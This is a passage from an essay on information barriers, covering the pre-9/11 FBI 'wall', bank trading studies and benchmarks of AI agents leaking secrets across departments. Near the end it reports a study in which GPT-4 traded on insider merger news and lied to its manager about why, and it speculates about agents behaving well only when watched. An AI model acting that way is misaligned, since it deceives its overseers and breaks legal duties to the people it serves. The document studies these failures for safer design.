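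The limit had a good reason. Under J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI spied on politicians, carried out unlawful wiretaps and, from 1956 to 1971, ran a covert programme against domestic groups and dissidents. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created a special court to approve surveillance of foreign powers and their agents inside the United States. To get a FISA warrant, investigators had to show that the target was the agent of a foreign power, whereas a criminal warrant required probable cause of a crime.

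The courts and the Justice Department read FISA as requiring that foreign intelligence be the "primary purpose" of the surveillance. Without that requirement, prosecutors could have used FISA to get around the rules on criminal warrants. If prosecution became the main purpose, the FISA court could end the surveillance and a trial judge could exclude the evidence. The department concluded that investigators could brief prosecutors on what they had learned, but prosecutors could not direct the surveillance.

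Attorney General Janet Reno put this into written procedures in July 1995. The procedures required the FBI to notify prosecutors in the department's Criminal Division when an intelligence investigation gave a reasonable indication of a significant federal crime, and they restricted the advice prosecutors could give in return. They did not restrict what FBI agents told each other or cover information from the CIA or the National Security Agency (NSA).

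### How practice became stricter than the rule

The Justice Department's Office of Intelligence Policy and Review (OIPR) presented FISA applications to the court. Its head had wanted all contact between the FBI and prosecutors to go through his office. The officials who drafted the 1995 procedures rejected this, but OIPR acted as gatekeeper anyway and the FBI went along. Agents with something to share asked the FBI's lawyers, who sent them to OIPR, which usually advised against contact. OIPR worried that the court would take mere contact as a sign that prosecutors were in charge. The FBI's deputy director had already told agents that going to prosecutors without OIPR's permission was a "career stopper".

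The chairman of a 1997 working group concluded that the FBI and OIPR were ignoring the procedures, and the department's inspector general reported in 1999 that agents had largely misunderstood them. Officials considered asking Reno to reissue the procedures, but decided there was little point in a memo that only repeated them. In 2000 she twice rejected a reform because OIPR did not agree to it.

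Meanwhile, the wall spread to people the procedures had never covered. In 2000, after learning of numerous errors in past applications, the FISA court barred anyone from sharing material from its Osama bin Laden warrants with prosecutors, or with FBI agents on related criminal cases, without its permission. Everyone who saw the material had to acknowledge the limits by signing a form that one FBI supervisor called "a contempt letter".

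The NSA had a similar problem with its own reports, a few of which drew on surveillance that required special handling. Separating those from the rest was difficult, so in December 1999 it put a warning on every report related to bin Laden, forbidding readers to share the contents with criminal investigators unless OIPR agreed. This was label creep in a system run by people, and a bank that labels its files for agents will be tempted to do the same because a broad label takes less work than a careful one.

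### June to September 2001

Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the future hijackers, had used their real names in the United States. On 11 June 2001 an FBI analyst met agents in New York who were investigating the bombing of the USS *Cole*, and showed them surveillance photographs from a meeting Mihdhar had attended in Kuala Lumpur. The agents asked why someone had been following these people.

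The analyst had found NSA reports that linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility. The agents would have recognised the link from an earlier case. But the reports carried the NSA's warning, so she said she couldn't share more because of "the wall". She did not ask for permission until late August. A CIA analyst in the room knew that Mihdhar had a US visa, and his information carried no such warning. Nobody asked him, and he didn't think it was his place to volunteer it.

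Mihdhar flew to New York on 4 July. When the FBI analyst discovered this in late August, she asked the New York office to find him, and one of the *Cole* investigators wanted to help. She told him that the wall kept criminal agents out of the search and that he had to destroy his copy of her request. He answered angrily that "someday someone will die". She already had permission to share the NSA's information with criminal agents, but she didn't tell him. According to the 9/11 Commission, the search went to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. The request was marked "routine", which gave him 30 days, and he was still making inquiries on 11 September.

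Agents in Minneapolis were also unsure of the rules that August. They suspected a flight student, Zacarias Moussaoui, of planning a hijacking and wanted to search his laptop. They believed they needed OIPR's permission to discuss a criminal case with the local prosecutor. The procedures actually required the Criminal Division's permission, but headquarters neither corrected the mistake nor asked anyone for permission. It also told the agents not to open a criminal case, for fear of how the FISA court might react. After headquarters gave up on a FISA warrant, the agents could still have gone to the prosecutor for an ordinary one, but witnesses told investigators that they hadn't thought of it.

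### How far the wall was to blame

John Ashcroft, the attorney general in 2001, blamed these failures on the 1995 procedures and on an earlier memorandum signed by Jamie Gorelick, Reno's former deputy. Grewe rejects this. Gorelick's memorandum applied to two New York cases that were over by 2001, and the procedures did not govern CIA or NSA information or conversations between FBI agents. Gorelick was a member of the commission that employed Grewe, which is a reason to read Grewe's defence carefully, but the defence is convincing about what the documents covered, and it rests mostly on that.

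The wall still discouraged sharing, even if no rule required people to withhold information. The NSA issued its warning because officials feared mixing intelligence with criminal work, and agents had learned over six years that silence was safer than sharing. It is harder to blame the wall for the CIA analyst's silence.

The 9/11 Commission argued that need-to-know assumes someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. Agencies punished staff for sharing too much but never for withholding information. The Commission wanted a "need-to-share" culture, with limits on access. Each report would separate the facts from the sources and methods behind them, so that agencies could circulate the facts widely. Readers could request more detail through a network that would apply access rules and keep an audit trail.

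It was also cautious about what better sharing would have achieved. With more resources and a different approach, the FBI might have found Mihdhar and Hazmi, but it would also have needed luck. Their detention alone could have derailed the plot.

A developer could recreate the FBI's incentives in an AI agent by penalising every leak in training and never penalising an unhelpful silence.

### Judging whether a disclosure fits its setting

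If need-to-know is too rigid and open sharing too loose, an agent needs some way to decide case by case. One way is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It describes a flow of information by the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. Changing one of these can make a proper flow improper. For example, a doctor may send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer.

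At the example bank, an access list could allow the advisory agent to tell the control room about the takeover and forbid it to tell the trading agent. The theory is more useful for requests the list doesn't cover. For example, the technology desk might ask the coordinating agent why the mergers team needs extra computing capacity this weekend. A discreet banker would say only that the team was busy.

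Most agents are not yet that discreet. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested computer-use agents on everyday personal-assistant requests that weren't designed to trick them. On average, the agents scored 68.8% for usefulness and 67.9% for leakage. Some leaked little partly because they refused the work, so the researchers also measured leakage only in runs where the agent attempted the task. By that measure, leakage among the most useful agents differed by as much as 84 percentage points. Only Claude Opus 4.7 was both capable and careful, so being capable evidently doesn't make an agent discreet.

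Researchers have tried to teach the missing skill in several ways. Lahjouji and Colaco describe a pipeline that extracts the information, classifies it and checks the result in separate steps, which leaks less than a single pass. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports training a model to reason about the setting before it answers and rewarding it for appropriate disclosure. About 700 synthetic examples were enough to substantially reduce improper disclosures on PrivacyLens, a human-annotated benchmark, without making the model less useful. Models may already learn most of the relevant social norms from ordinary text and need only a little practice applying them.

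### Training against an opponent

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, used a harder form of practice. Their agent acts for a client and deals with someone whose interests differ, such as a landlord negotiating a lease. It may use the client's private information but should not give the other side an advantage. Without special training, GPT-5.5 disclosed a renter's budget and lease constraints.

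In training, the agent writes a reply, and a second model plays the opponent. The opponent has not seen the client's file. It reads the conversation and lists the private facts it can work out, and a judge model compares that list with the real secrets. The agent therefore loses marks for what it gives away indirectly as well as for what it states. The leakage score is:

L = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

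Each secret has a weight w from 1 to 3 for its severity, and s measures how much of it the opponent recovered, from 0 to 1. The judge also gives a score U, from 0 to 1, for how far the reply advances the client's task. The reward is:

R = U − 0.5L

Suppose an agent is negotiating for the example bank's client and has two secrets, the client's highest price (weight 3) and its deadline (weight 2). A reply that reveals the deadline but nothing about the price has a leakage of 2/5, or 0.4. If the reply's task score is 0.67, subtracting the leakage penalty of 0.20 gives a reward of 0.47.

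The researchers trained three small models and compared them with two leading commercial ones that had no such training:

| Model | Leakage before | Leakage after | Task score before | Task score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | – | 65.8% | – |
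| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | – | 65.0% | – |

A small open model ended up leaking less than Claude Opus 4.8, but became slightly less useful. Prompting the models to reason about loyalty was much less dependable. It roughly halved Llama's leakage, barely affected Marin's and slightly increased Claude's.

The opponent's guesses seem important to the method. When Huang and colleagues left them out and compared each reply directly with the list of secrets, leakage was 22.6 points higher. Qwen and Llama also kept more than 80% of their improvement against an opponent they had not trained with. The models did not appear to have learned to lie instead, since at most 3.1% of replies contained false or misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after training.

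Most of the remaining leaks came from over-explaining, where the agent made a legitimate request and then added a supporting fact that nobody had asked for. The coordinating agent's tip about heavy trading volume was that kind of mistake, so this training might well have prevented it.

But under this reward, a reply can make up for revealing secrets by making progress on the task. A reply that completed the task and revealed every secret would score 0.5, while one that revealed nothing and made a little progress would score 0.33. That may be reasonable in haggling, where admitting to a deadline can close a deal, but a bank can't reveal material nonpublic information to complete a task.

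Loyalty can also lead the trading agent to misuse the takeover plan, because it works for the bank and the bank would profit from using the plan. Huang and colleagues say that legal duties take priority over loyalty, but they left out cases where the law requires disclosure, and their tests don't show how an agent would behave when its principal would gain from breaking the law.

### Project Titan

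Discretion also depends on having the relevant facts. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives an example of an agent that lacks them. A company's research department is working on a project called Titan, which is secret under a nondisclosure agreement. The department's agent notes in an internal log that it has fixed a bug in the Titan module. A marketing agent, instructed to keep customers informed, reads the log and drafts an email to customers about recent improvements. Bug fixes are normally good news, and the marketing agent has no information indicating that the name Titan is secret, so training it to be more discreet would not help.

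Wu and Gong, of the software company Atlassian, call this a *context-fragmented violation*. Each action passes a check against what the acting agent's department knows, but together the actions break one of the organisation's rules.

They prove that no check limited to one department's information can reliably catch such a violation. In a hypothetical second company, the marketing agent sees exactly the same things, but Titan is already public, so sending the email is fine there though it was wrong in the original company. A check that uses only marketing's information receives the same input in both cases and has to give the same answer, so it must be wrong in one of them, even if a more intelligent model runs it.

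Restrictions can also disappear as agents rewrite each other's text, which Wu and Gong call *semantic laundering*. In their example, "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" becomes "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project" and then "Improved login security". A keyword filter would find nothing in the last version, which arguably no longer contains a secret. But software can't easily tell a harmless summary from a takeover tip in equally bland words.

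To measure the problem, they built 200 workflows for 17 agents in seven departments. In 160 of them, carrying out the task would break a rule, and the other 40 were legitimate. Each agent knew only the data rules it would realistically know in its job, and none of the data carried a confidentiality label. The table gives the share of the 160 risky workflows in which each model broke a rule, with and without the system that Wu and Gong propose as a remedy:

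| Model | Violations without the remedy | Violations with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.8% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.2% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.6% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 88.1% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97.5% | 5.0% |

The violations occurred mainly when data crossed from one department to another. When it stayed within a department, the best models almost never broke a rule. This is good evidence that missing context causes many of the violations. The differences between models probably come more from safety training than from ability, since GPT-5.4 did far worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6. The more careful models also completed fewer tasks because of their caution.

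Another of Wu and Gong's results gives less support to the view that agents need judgement. They wrote a simple rule-based checker and gave it every sensitivity label and the full list of which departments could share data. It agreed with the benchmark's answers in 98.5% of cases, so these decisions needed very little judgement once someone had supplied the facts.

### Sending the restriction without the secret

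Wu and Gong agree that walls leave agents without the context they need, but they don't rely on the agents to fix this. Their remedy, Distributed Sentinel, is a form of information-flow control. A small program called a sidecar runs alongside each agent and intercepts its messages and tool calls.

When the research agent writes its log, its sidecar attaches a signed token that points to Titan's entry in the research department's records. The token stays with anything derived from the log, however much another agent rewords it. When the marketing agent tries to send its email, its sidecar checks with the research sidecar whether material from that entry may go to an external audience. The research sidecar replies that it may not, so the email isn't sent. The marketing agent receives no information about what Titan is or why it is secret.

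An FBI analyst with a system like this could have gotten an answer during the June meeting, without waiting for a lawyer. The answer might still have been no, because the software would also have enforced the NSA's blanket warning.

On the benchmark, Distributed Sentinel caught 96% of the violations. GPT-5.4, which judged each action without information from other departments, caught 74%, and a keyword filter caught 48%. Without the tokens, Distributed Sentinel's F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that were correct, fell from 0.95 to 0.53. The checks added about a tenth of a second to each action.

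Wu and Gong's system appears to block much more legitimate work than they suggest. Going by their published accuracy figures, it blocked about 11 of the 40 legitimate workflows, a higher rate than the 11.1% of legitimate tasks that Jing's controls refused. The two simpler methods blocked none. Yet the 24 engineers, developers and compliance officers who reviewed a sample of the system's decisions estimated that it would block under 2% of legitimate operations. An independent test would be more persuasive, because Wu and Gong wrote both the benchmark and the system, and their sample code includes a rule for spotting side-channel leaks, the category in which both simpler methods caught nothing.

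The system also assumes that no attacker has taken over an agent and that every restriction appears in some department's structured records. Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but Wu and Gong acknowledge that a malicious sidecar could extract more by sending many queries.

### Facts that the agent cannot see

A single agent can run into the same problem. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, also from 2026, Wu and Gong describe a user who asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with David Liu, a new engineer. The folder contains a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet", and the assistant shares all three. The sheet is a confidential staffing plan, with guidance on pay, that the human resources department had put there temporarily. The user meant no harm, the assistant had access to the folder, and the file's name didn't indicate that it was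 confidential.

Wu and Gong tested five models on 60 risky requests of this kind and 60 safe ones, and reviewed all 600 results by hand. The models broke a rule in 90% to 98% of the risky cases. The models' instructions probably made this worse by telling them to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions.

Adding the company's general rules to the prompt reduced the violation rate across the five models from 95.3% to 40.7%, although the prompt still didn't identify the files or people that the rules applied to. The rate fell to 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. An external checker with access to the missing facts, such as which file was restricted and which contact had left the company, classified 93.0% of the results correctly, compared with 68.8% for a filter with access to only the visible text.

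The bank could also put those facts into the agent's context. This would often be safe when the fact is that a file is restricted to human resources or that a contact has left, but warning the trading agent not to touch the target's shares would reveal the target's name. More context can also increase leaks. In *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark for workplace agents, longer entries made GPT-5 more useful but also made it leak more. The bank would do better to keep its most valuable secrets outside the agent and have software check each action against them.

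## Whether barriers hold when crossing them pays

When a bank's lending side tips off its trading desk about a borrower, both departments gain, and the investors who sold the bank their shares rarely learn why it was buying. Lee, Nathan and Wang (2024) point out in *China Walls* that regulators therefore can't count on lawsuits between the parties to expose a leak, as they can in many other areas of business. Sceptics conclude that no barrier can last when everyone it restrains would profit from breaching it. Defenders think that separate offices, monitoring and fines can keep a barrier working despite the temptation.

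The same question arises within a single AI agent. Telling the trading agent about a takeover plan, so that it can avoid the target's shares, makes sense only if the agent can know the plan without using it to make money.

### German banks and their borrowers' shares

German banks may lend to a company and also trade its shares for their own profit (proprietary trading). After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States banned proprietary trading by banks with insured deposits. An expert group proposed a similar ban for the European Union, but member states disagreed, and the EU relied on organisational measures such as information barriers.

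Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2023) tested those barriers in *Know Your Customer*, which they revised in July 2026. They combined two sets of confidential records that supervisors had not previously linked. The central bank's credit register shows who lends to whom, and the market regulator BaFin's records show every trade by every bank with a German licence. The study covers 47 banks, 618 listed companies and about 168 million trades around 39,994 corporate events between 2012 and 2017, from routine earnings reports to profit warnings and mergers.

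A bank counts as a company's relationship bank if it is the largest lender or provides at least a quarter of the company's loans. For each event, the researchers measured what each bank did in the preceding two weeks:

net purchases = 10,000 × (shares bought − shares sold) / shares outstanding

A score of 1 means that the bank bought one ten-thousandth of the company.

They then compared the relationship bank with other banks before the same event, which removes the effect of anything all traders could have anticipated. At the same time, they compared each bank's trading in its borrowers' shares with its trading in other companies from the same industry, because a bank that is good at trading carmakers' shares should do well whether or not it lends to those carmakers.

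Relationship banks bought more before good news and sold more before bad news. The effect was strongest for unscheduled announcements about earnings and dividends, which should have been the hardest to trade ahead of. It was clear when the announcement moved the share price by more than 2% relative to the market, but undetectable for smaller moves. The banks built up their positions in the two weeks before good news and sold roughly the same amount within a month after it.

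The researchers also counted how often a bank traded in the right direction before one of these larger surprises and then reversed the trade. A bank trading at random would do both 25% of the time. Banks without a lending relationship did both 25.8% of the time, barely better than chance. A lending relationship added 6.2 percentage points to that rate.

### Ruling out expertise

Banks may lend to companies they already understand, and the same understanding could help their traders. If so, the results would be weak evidence of leaks. Haselmann and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways.

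The first test covered banks that gained or lost a borrower during the study. If expertise explained a bank's trading advantage, the advantage should have existed before the first loan and faded slowly after the last. But a bank traded unusually well in a company's shares only while it had a lending relationship with that company.

They also looked at new loans, because German law requires a bank to obtain financial information from a company before lending to it. In the quarter after a large new loan, the bank's extra purchases before good news were more than three times as large as in other quarters with the same borrower.

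The most persuasive test concerns events that involve two companies, such as a merger, where the bank lends to only one. The bank's traders were about 20 percentage points more likely to make a well-timed trade and reversal in the other company's shares. They had no advantage before that company's events that did not involve the borrower. The test has only 742 observations, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the pattern is hard to explain by expertise alone because the advantage appeared only when the bank's client was involved.

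*Financial Conglomerates and Information Barriers* (Tuch, 2014) proposed that regulators use statistical tests of this kind to rule out skill and coincidence. A bank could test its own agents the same way, by comparing the trading agent's results in shares of companies the advisory agent is working on with its results in shares of similar companies. The test would catch hints that a search of the agents' messages could not find.

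### What the trades earned

Haselmann and colleagues estimate that each lending relationship added about €400,000 a quarter to a bank's trading profits. Relationship banks averaged 11 such borrowers at a time, which implies about €4.4 million a quarter for each bank. A stricter comparison, within the same pairing of bank and company, doubles the estimate to about €800,000 per relationship, but that figure is not statistically significant. The banks lost a little money on average when trading shares of companies that weren't their borrowers, which gave their trading desks a strong reason to welcome tips.

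Some of the trading looks deliberate. Relationship banks tended to build their well-timed positions from many small orders, and the same bank traded the same company's shares differently once it became a major lender. The unusual trading also disappeared before announcements that moved the price by more than 10%, and almost all the insider-trading cases in BaFin's annual reports involved announcements of that size. But traders also split orders to avoid moving the price, and the banks may not have known about the very largest surprises, so these patterns are weaker evidence than the trading itself.

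Other traders seem to have been suspicious of relationship banks. When two parties trade directly instead of through an exchange, each knows who the other is. In these trades, relationship banks got worse prices on their borrowers' shares, by a little over a fifth of the usual gap between buying and selling prices.

### A route through risk management

The researchers could observe trades but not conversations. A loan officer may have told a trader outright or conveyed the information without saying it. *Turning a blind eye* (2020), an anthropological study of New York investment banks, describes staff crossing barriers through unspoken exchanges that are not in themselves illegal.

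Information can also cross the wall by an official route. Banking rules require a central risk management unit to oversee the whole bank, so it has information from both sides. Suppose the trading desk has sold a borrower's shares short, and the lending side learns that someone is about to buy the company at a high price. The risk managers are not allowed to tell the desk about the offer, but if they reduce the desk's limit for short positions in that company, the traders can guess that good news is coming.

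Haselmann and colleagues looked for signs of this by checking what each bank held 15 days before an event. The table shows how much higher relationship banks' net purchases were than other banks', using the same scale as before:

| Position 15 days earlier | Before good news | Before bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Short (gains if the price falls) | +0.81 | No clear effect |
| Long (gains if the price rises) | +0.16 | −0.25 |
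| None | +0.04 | No clear effect |

The banks mostly got out of positions that were about to lose money, as they would if risk managers had intervened. A trader with a direct tip would also want to get out, but would have just as much reason to open a new position, and banks with no position hardly did so. This slightly favours the risk management explanation, although a bank with no position may just be one that seldom trades the share.

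If the explanation is right, a bank could follow its prudential rules and still lose the protection of Article 9, which requires that nobody who may have influenced a trade held the inside information. The explanation would also mean that information can cross a barrier without anyone intending to profit.

### Dealers and funds in the shekel market

Lee and colleagues studied a barrier that seems to work, using the Bank of Israel's records of about 20 million currency trades involving the shekel from January 2019 to March 2024. Many international banking groups in this market own both a dealer, which trades with customers, and several investment funds. A barrier separates the dealer from the group's funds, but not the funds from each other. Foreign regulators, chiefly the SEC, enforce these barriers. Israeli regulators don't need to, because Israeli law prevents a local group from owning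 both kinds of firm.

Dealers did about $2.8 billion of business with funds each day. Over more than five years, their trades with funds in their own groups totaled $5.51. Dealers could still share information with these funds without trading with them, so Lee and colleagues looked for signs of that.

The researchers assumed that a firm making an exceptionally large trade has probably learned something valuable. They took the largest 0.1% of each firm's trades and checked whether trading by related firms jumped at the same time, compared with trading by firms unconnected to the trader. To check that the method could detect sharing, they also applied it to outside firms that regularly dealt with the trader, excluding any that traded with it on the day of the large trade or in the next five trading days.

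The estimates below come from the December 2024 version of the paper, whose headline figures the researchers have since revised. They give the rise in a firm's trading on the day of the large trade, in standard deviations of its daily volume:

| Firm making the large trade | Firm that might respond | Rise in trading |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer | Funds in its own group, behind a barrier | None detected (at most 0.53) |
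| Dealer | Outside funds that often trade with it | 0.76 |
| Fund | Dealer in its own group, behind a barrier | None detected (at most 0.08) |
| Fund | Outside dealers that often trade with it | 0.19 |
| Fund | Other funds in its group, with no barrier | 1.80 |

The last row excludes funds that use the same dealers, since a shared dealer could have tipped off both. The large figure in that row suggests that firms in the same group share information eagerly when nothing stops them. So the barrier, rather than a lack of interest, probably explains why dealers and their sister funds did not share information.

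The result is firmer for information passing from funds to dealers, where the researchers can rule out any response close to that of outside dealers. For information passing from dealers to funds, they cannot rule out a rise of 0.53, about two-thirds of the response of outside funds, so they could have missed a moderate leak.

The same version also contains an exception. When both the dealer and the fund did an unusually large share of their business in currency swaps, in which two parties exchange currencies and later reverse the exchange, firms on opposite sides of a barrier responded to each other. This result deserves another look because the response ran in both directions, although Lee and colleagues tested many subgroups and one or two will look significant by chance. They found no sign that barriers weakened in crises such as the start of the pandemic, but their estimate for leaks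 from dealers to funds in those periods is very imprecise.

### Earlier studies

Most earlier research found leaks. Haselmann and colleagues cite Massa and Rehman, who found that mutual funds traded profitably in companies that borrowed from a bank in the same group, and Ivashina and Sun, who found that investors who took part in a company's loans did unusually well in its shares around major changes to the loan terms. Chen and Martin's research, summarised in *Do Bank Affiliated Analysts Benefit from Lending*, found that a bank's analysts forecast its borrowers' earnings more accurately, but only if the bank had arranged the loan rather than just joined it. The main exception is Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu, who found little evidence that investment banks' clients or market makers traded on the banks' advisory work. They argued that studies based on quarterly holdings were too coarse to be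 trusted, but that criticism doesn't apply to Haselmann and colleagues, who also had data on individual trades. Lee and colleagues object instead that none of these older samples extends beyond 2013, and that regulators have tightened the rules since.

### Why the two main studies disagree

Lee and colleagues suggest that the period studied may explain the difference. Between 2012 and 2017, US regulators were still phasing in the reforms that followed the financial crisis, and the shekel data begin later. This may be part of the answer, but the suspicious trading looked similar before and after Germany passed its own law in 2013 to separate risky trading from deposit-taking. Repeating the German study with recent data would test this explanation.

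The kind of information probably matters more. A lender may know about a profit warning or a takeover for weeks, which gives it time to drop a hint. The larger surprises in the German study moved the share price by an average of 6.5%. A currency dealer might know that a large customer is about to sell, but that information loses its value within days, so the dealer would have to tell a sister fund almost immediately, through channels that compliance staff monitor.

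The method used for the shekel market would also have trouble detecting such hints. It relies on a jump in trading within a few days of a large trade, whereas the German banks spread their purchases over two weeks in small orders. If information leaking between dealers and funds led to similarly slow trading, the jump might be too small to measure.

Enforcement differs as well. The SEC routinely fines firms for weak barriers alone. Lee and colleagues report that, in response, those firms give staff on each side separate entrances and soundproofed offices, impose a cooling-off period on people who change sides, and record all confidential information that reaches an executive above the wall. German supervisors would have struggled even to see the pattern that Haselmann and colleagues found, because one agency held the loan records and another the trading records.

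Finally, the two barriers separate different things. A dealer and a fund are distinct businesses, and the fund mostly invests other people's money, so the group has less reason to manage their risks together. A bank's loans and its own share trading both put its capital at risk, and a department required by law has to respond to both. Heavy fines can discourage conversations across the barrier, but the bank must still keep that department. This may be the most useful difference for anyone designing a system of agents. The advisory and trading agents could be as separate as a dealer and a fund, unless a third agent adjusts what one does in response to the other.

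### What agents tell their colleagues

AI agents lack a trader's financial motives, but their developers train them to complete tasks, and a secret can be useful for completing one.

*CI-Work* measures how often agents include secrets in ordinary workplace messages. In each of its 125 invented tasks, an agent searches a user's emails, chats and meeting notes, then writes to someone on the user's behalf. In the standard version, the search returns four items the recipient needs and four sensitive items the agent should withhold, and the agent has to work out which are which. A message that reveals any sensitive item counts as a violation. GPT-5.2 generated the material and marked the results, agreeing with human markers 83% to 91% of the time.

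| Model | Violations, to superiors | Violations, to subordinates | Violations, all messages | Needed items included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.3% | 11.8% | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.0% | 16.0% | 21.3% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 12.0% | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.5% | 12.0% | 25.9% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5 | 36.0% | 24.0% | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 46.7% | 16.0% | 31.1% | 96.2% |
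| o3 | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.2% | 92.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 52.0% | 40.0% | 42.6% | 87.7% |
| Grok-3 | 64.0% | 32.0% | 50.9% | 95.0% |

(The paper's appendix calls the last model Grok-4.)

Every model revealed more to superiors than to subordinates. The models may have learned that a boss is entitled to a full account, which is often true, but an information barrier has to override that assumption. In the example bank, the advisory agent might treat the coordinating agent as a boss because it assigns the advisory agent's work.

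Models that included more of what the recipient needed tended to leak more. DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest violations but left out nearly half the necessary information. Instructing GPT-5 to withhold sensitive material reduced its violations from 27.8% to 21.3%, but also reduced the share of needed items it included from 93% to 81%. Giving it more time to reason made little difference. Among three versions of GPT-4.1, the larger ones were more useful and leaked more.

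### Agents with a written list of secrets

Unlike *CI-Work*, *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives every agent an explicit list of facts that it must not share. It places three to five agents in each of 160 workplace scenarios. In one scenario, a manager, a human resources agent and a finance agent plan layoffs, and the human resources agent may not reveal that a particular employee is on protected leave. Agents can speak to the whole group or send private messages.

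With ordinary instructions, the rate of serious violations was 24.3% for Llama-4-Maverick, 10.6% for GPT-5-nano, about 9% for GPT-4o and 8.1% for GPT-5. The rate was lower for Qwen3-235B (3.5%) and DeepSeek-R1 (1.5%), but both performed poorly overall and sometimes sent messages to the wrong names or in the wrong format. Across all models, 30.9% of scenarios contained at least one violation.

The scenarios also gave each agent a reason to probe, because its objective alluded to one or two facts that another agent had to protect. But the agents were poor at asking questions. In about 80% of the cases where an agent failed to properly request information it was allowed to know, it had not asked anyone at all. More persistent agents might have extracted many more secrets.

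Yet the agents could protect secrets without becoming less helpful. In one set of runs, the model analysed before each turn what the other agents knew, what they wanted and what it might reveal to them. GPT-4o's violation rate fell to 1.9% and Llama-4-Maverick's to 6.7%, and both became better at sharing what they were supposed to share. The clear lists may explain why protecting secrets interfered with sharing so much less here than in *CI-Work*, since an agent that is unsure what is secret can only protect it by saying less about everything.

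Newer models have outperformed all of those on both benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.7's results in *Capable but Careless* suggest that a model can be useful without high leakage. But none of these tests gave the agent an incentive comparable to €400,000 a quarter.

### Whether pressure to finish works like profit

The closest equivalent in these benchmarks to a reward for crossing a barrier is pressure from the user. In a further experiment on GPT-5 alone, *CI-Work* varied the user's instructions. Violations rose substantially when the user stressed that the task was important and asked the agent to be thorough, and nearly doubled when the user also listed places to look without checking them for sensitive material.

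GPT-5's leaks look more like confusion under conflicting demands than a decision to cross a barrier for gain. Under the user's demands, it broke the rules more often but also left out more of the information that the recipient needed, so it gained nothing by leaking. It put the secrets openly in a message to a colleague, whereas the German banks traded on borrowers' news when it paid and apparently took some trouble to hide it.

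How a bank should prevent leaks depends on why the agent leaks. Monitoring and penalties deter people who weigh the risk of being caught. They won't deter an agent that leaks because it is confused, but that agent may improve if the bank labels secrets clearly and gives it fewer documents. An agent that leaks when it stands to gain would be harder to manage, because it might behave well only when it thought someone was checking.

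These benchmarks also test only whether an agent reveals a secret, but an agent can keep a secret and still trade on it. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this in 2023 by having GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio for a struggling firm. A colleague told it about a forthcoming merger. The scenario made it clear that management disapproved of insider trading, but GPT-4 usually bought the shares anyway and then gave its manager a false reason. It did this less often when the researchers reduced the pressure. This behaviour is much closer to the German traders', but the study tested only one scenario, with a model that is now long out of date.

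### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would vary the payoff from using a secret while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could run many copies of a current trading agent in the same simulated market, all instructed not to trade on confidential information. Half the copies would also have the takeover plan in their context. Since the copies would otherwise be identical, any consistent difference in how much of the target they bought would come from the plan. Haselmann and colleagues could only approximate this comparison by using other banks and other companies.

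The researchers would then change one condition at a time: how much the agent's score depends on profit, how urgently its manager demands results, and how likely compliance staff are to review the trades. If the agent bought more of the target when the potential profit was higher and less when a review was likely, it would be behaving like a tempted trader. If urgency increased breaches even when the secret was worthless, confusion would be the better explanation.

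To test a barrier, the researchers would give the plan only to an advisory agent and let it exchange legitimate messages with a trading agent. In some runs, each agent's score would depend on its own work. In others, both scores would depend on the bank's total profit, so both agents would gain from a leak. The researchers should judge the result by what the trading agent buys rather than by searching the messages for the target's name. They would also need many runs, because a benchmark of 125 cases could easily miss a leak that happens in one task out of a thousand. At that rate, a bank whose agents handle thousands of tasks a day would have several leaks a day.

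## People and systems that see both sides

Every information barrier has people who can see both sides of it. Technicians run the computers on both sides, compliance staff keep the watch list, and risk managers add up what the whole bank could lose. In the German banks, risk managers may have tipped off traders by changing the traders' limits. A bank needs these people, but any of them can pass information across the barrier, often by accident.

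People and systems that see both sides of an information barrier don't all need the same access. A compliance officer has to know about a takeover to check who is trading ahead of it. A technician only has to keep the database running, but can usually read its contents because nobody has restricted that access. A database that holds records from both sides is also above the wall, and so is everyone who can log in to it.

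### Virtu's shared passwords

Virtu Americas, a US broker-dealer, told customers that two of its businesses were walled off from each other. One executed orders for large institutions, typically for a commission, and the other traded for Virtu's own profit. In a September complaint, the SEC (2023) alleged that for about fifteen months from January 2018, practically anyone at the firm and its affiliates could open a database of customers' completed trades. They needed only one of two generic usernames and passwords, which staff widely knew and shared. The records showed the customer's name, the security, whether the customer bought or sold, the price, and the volume.

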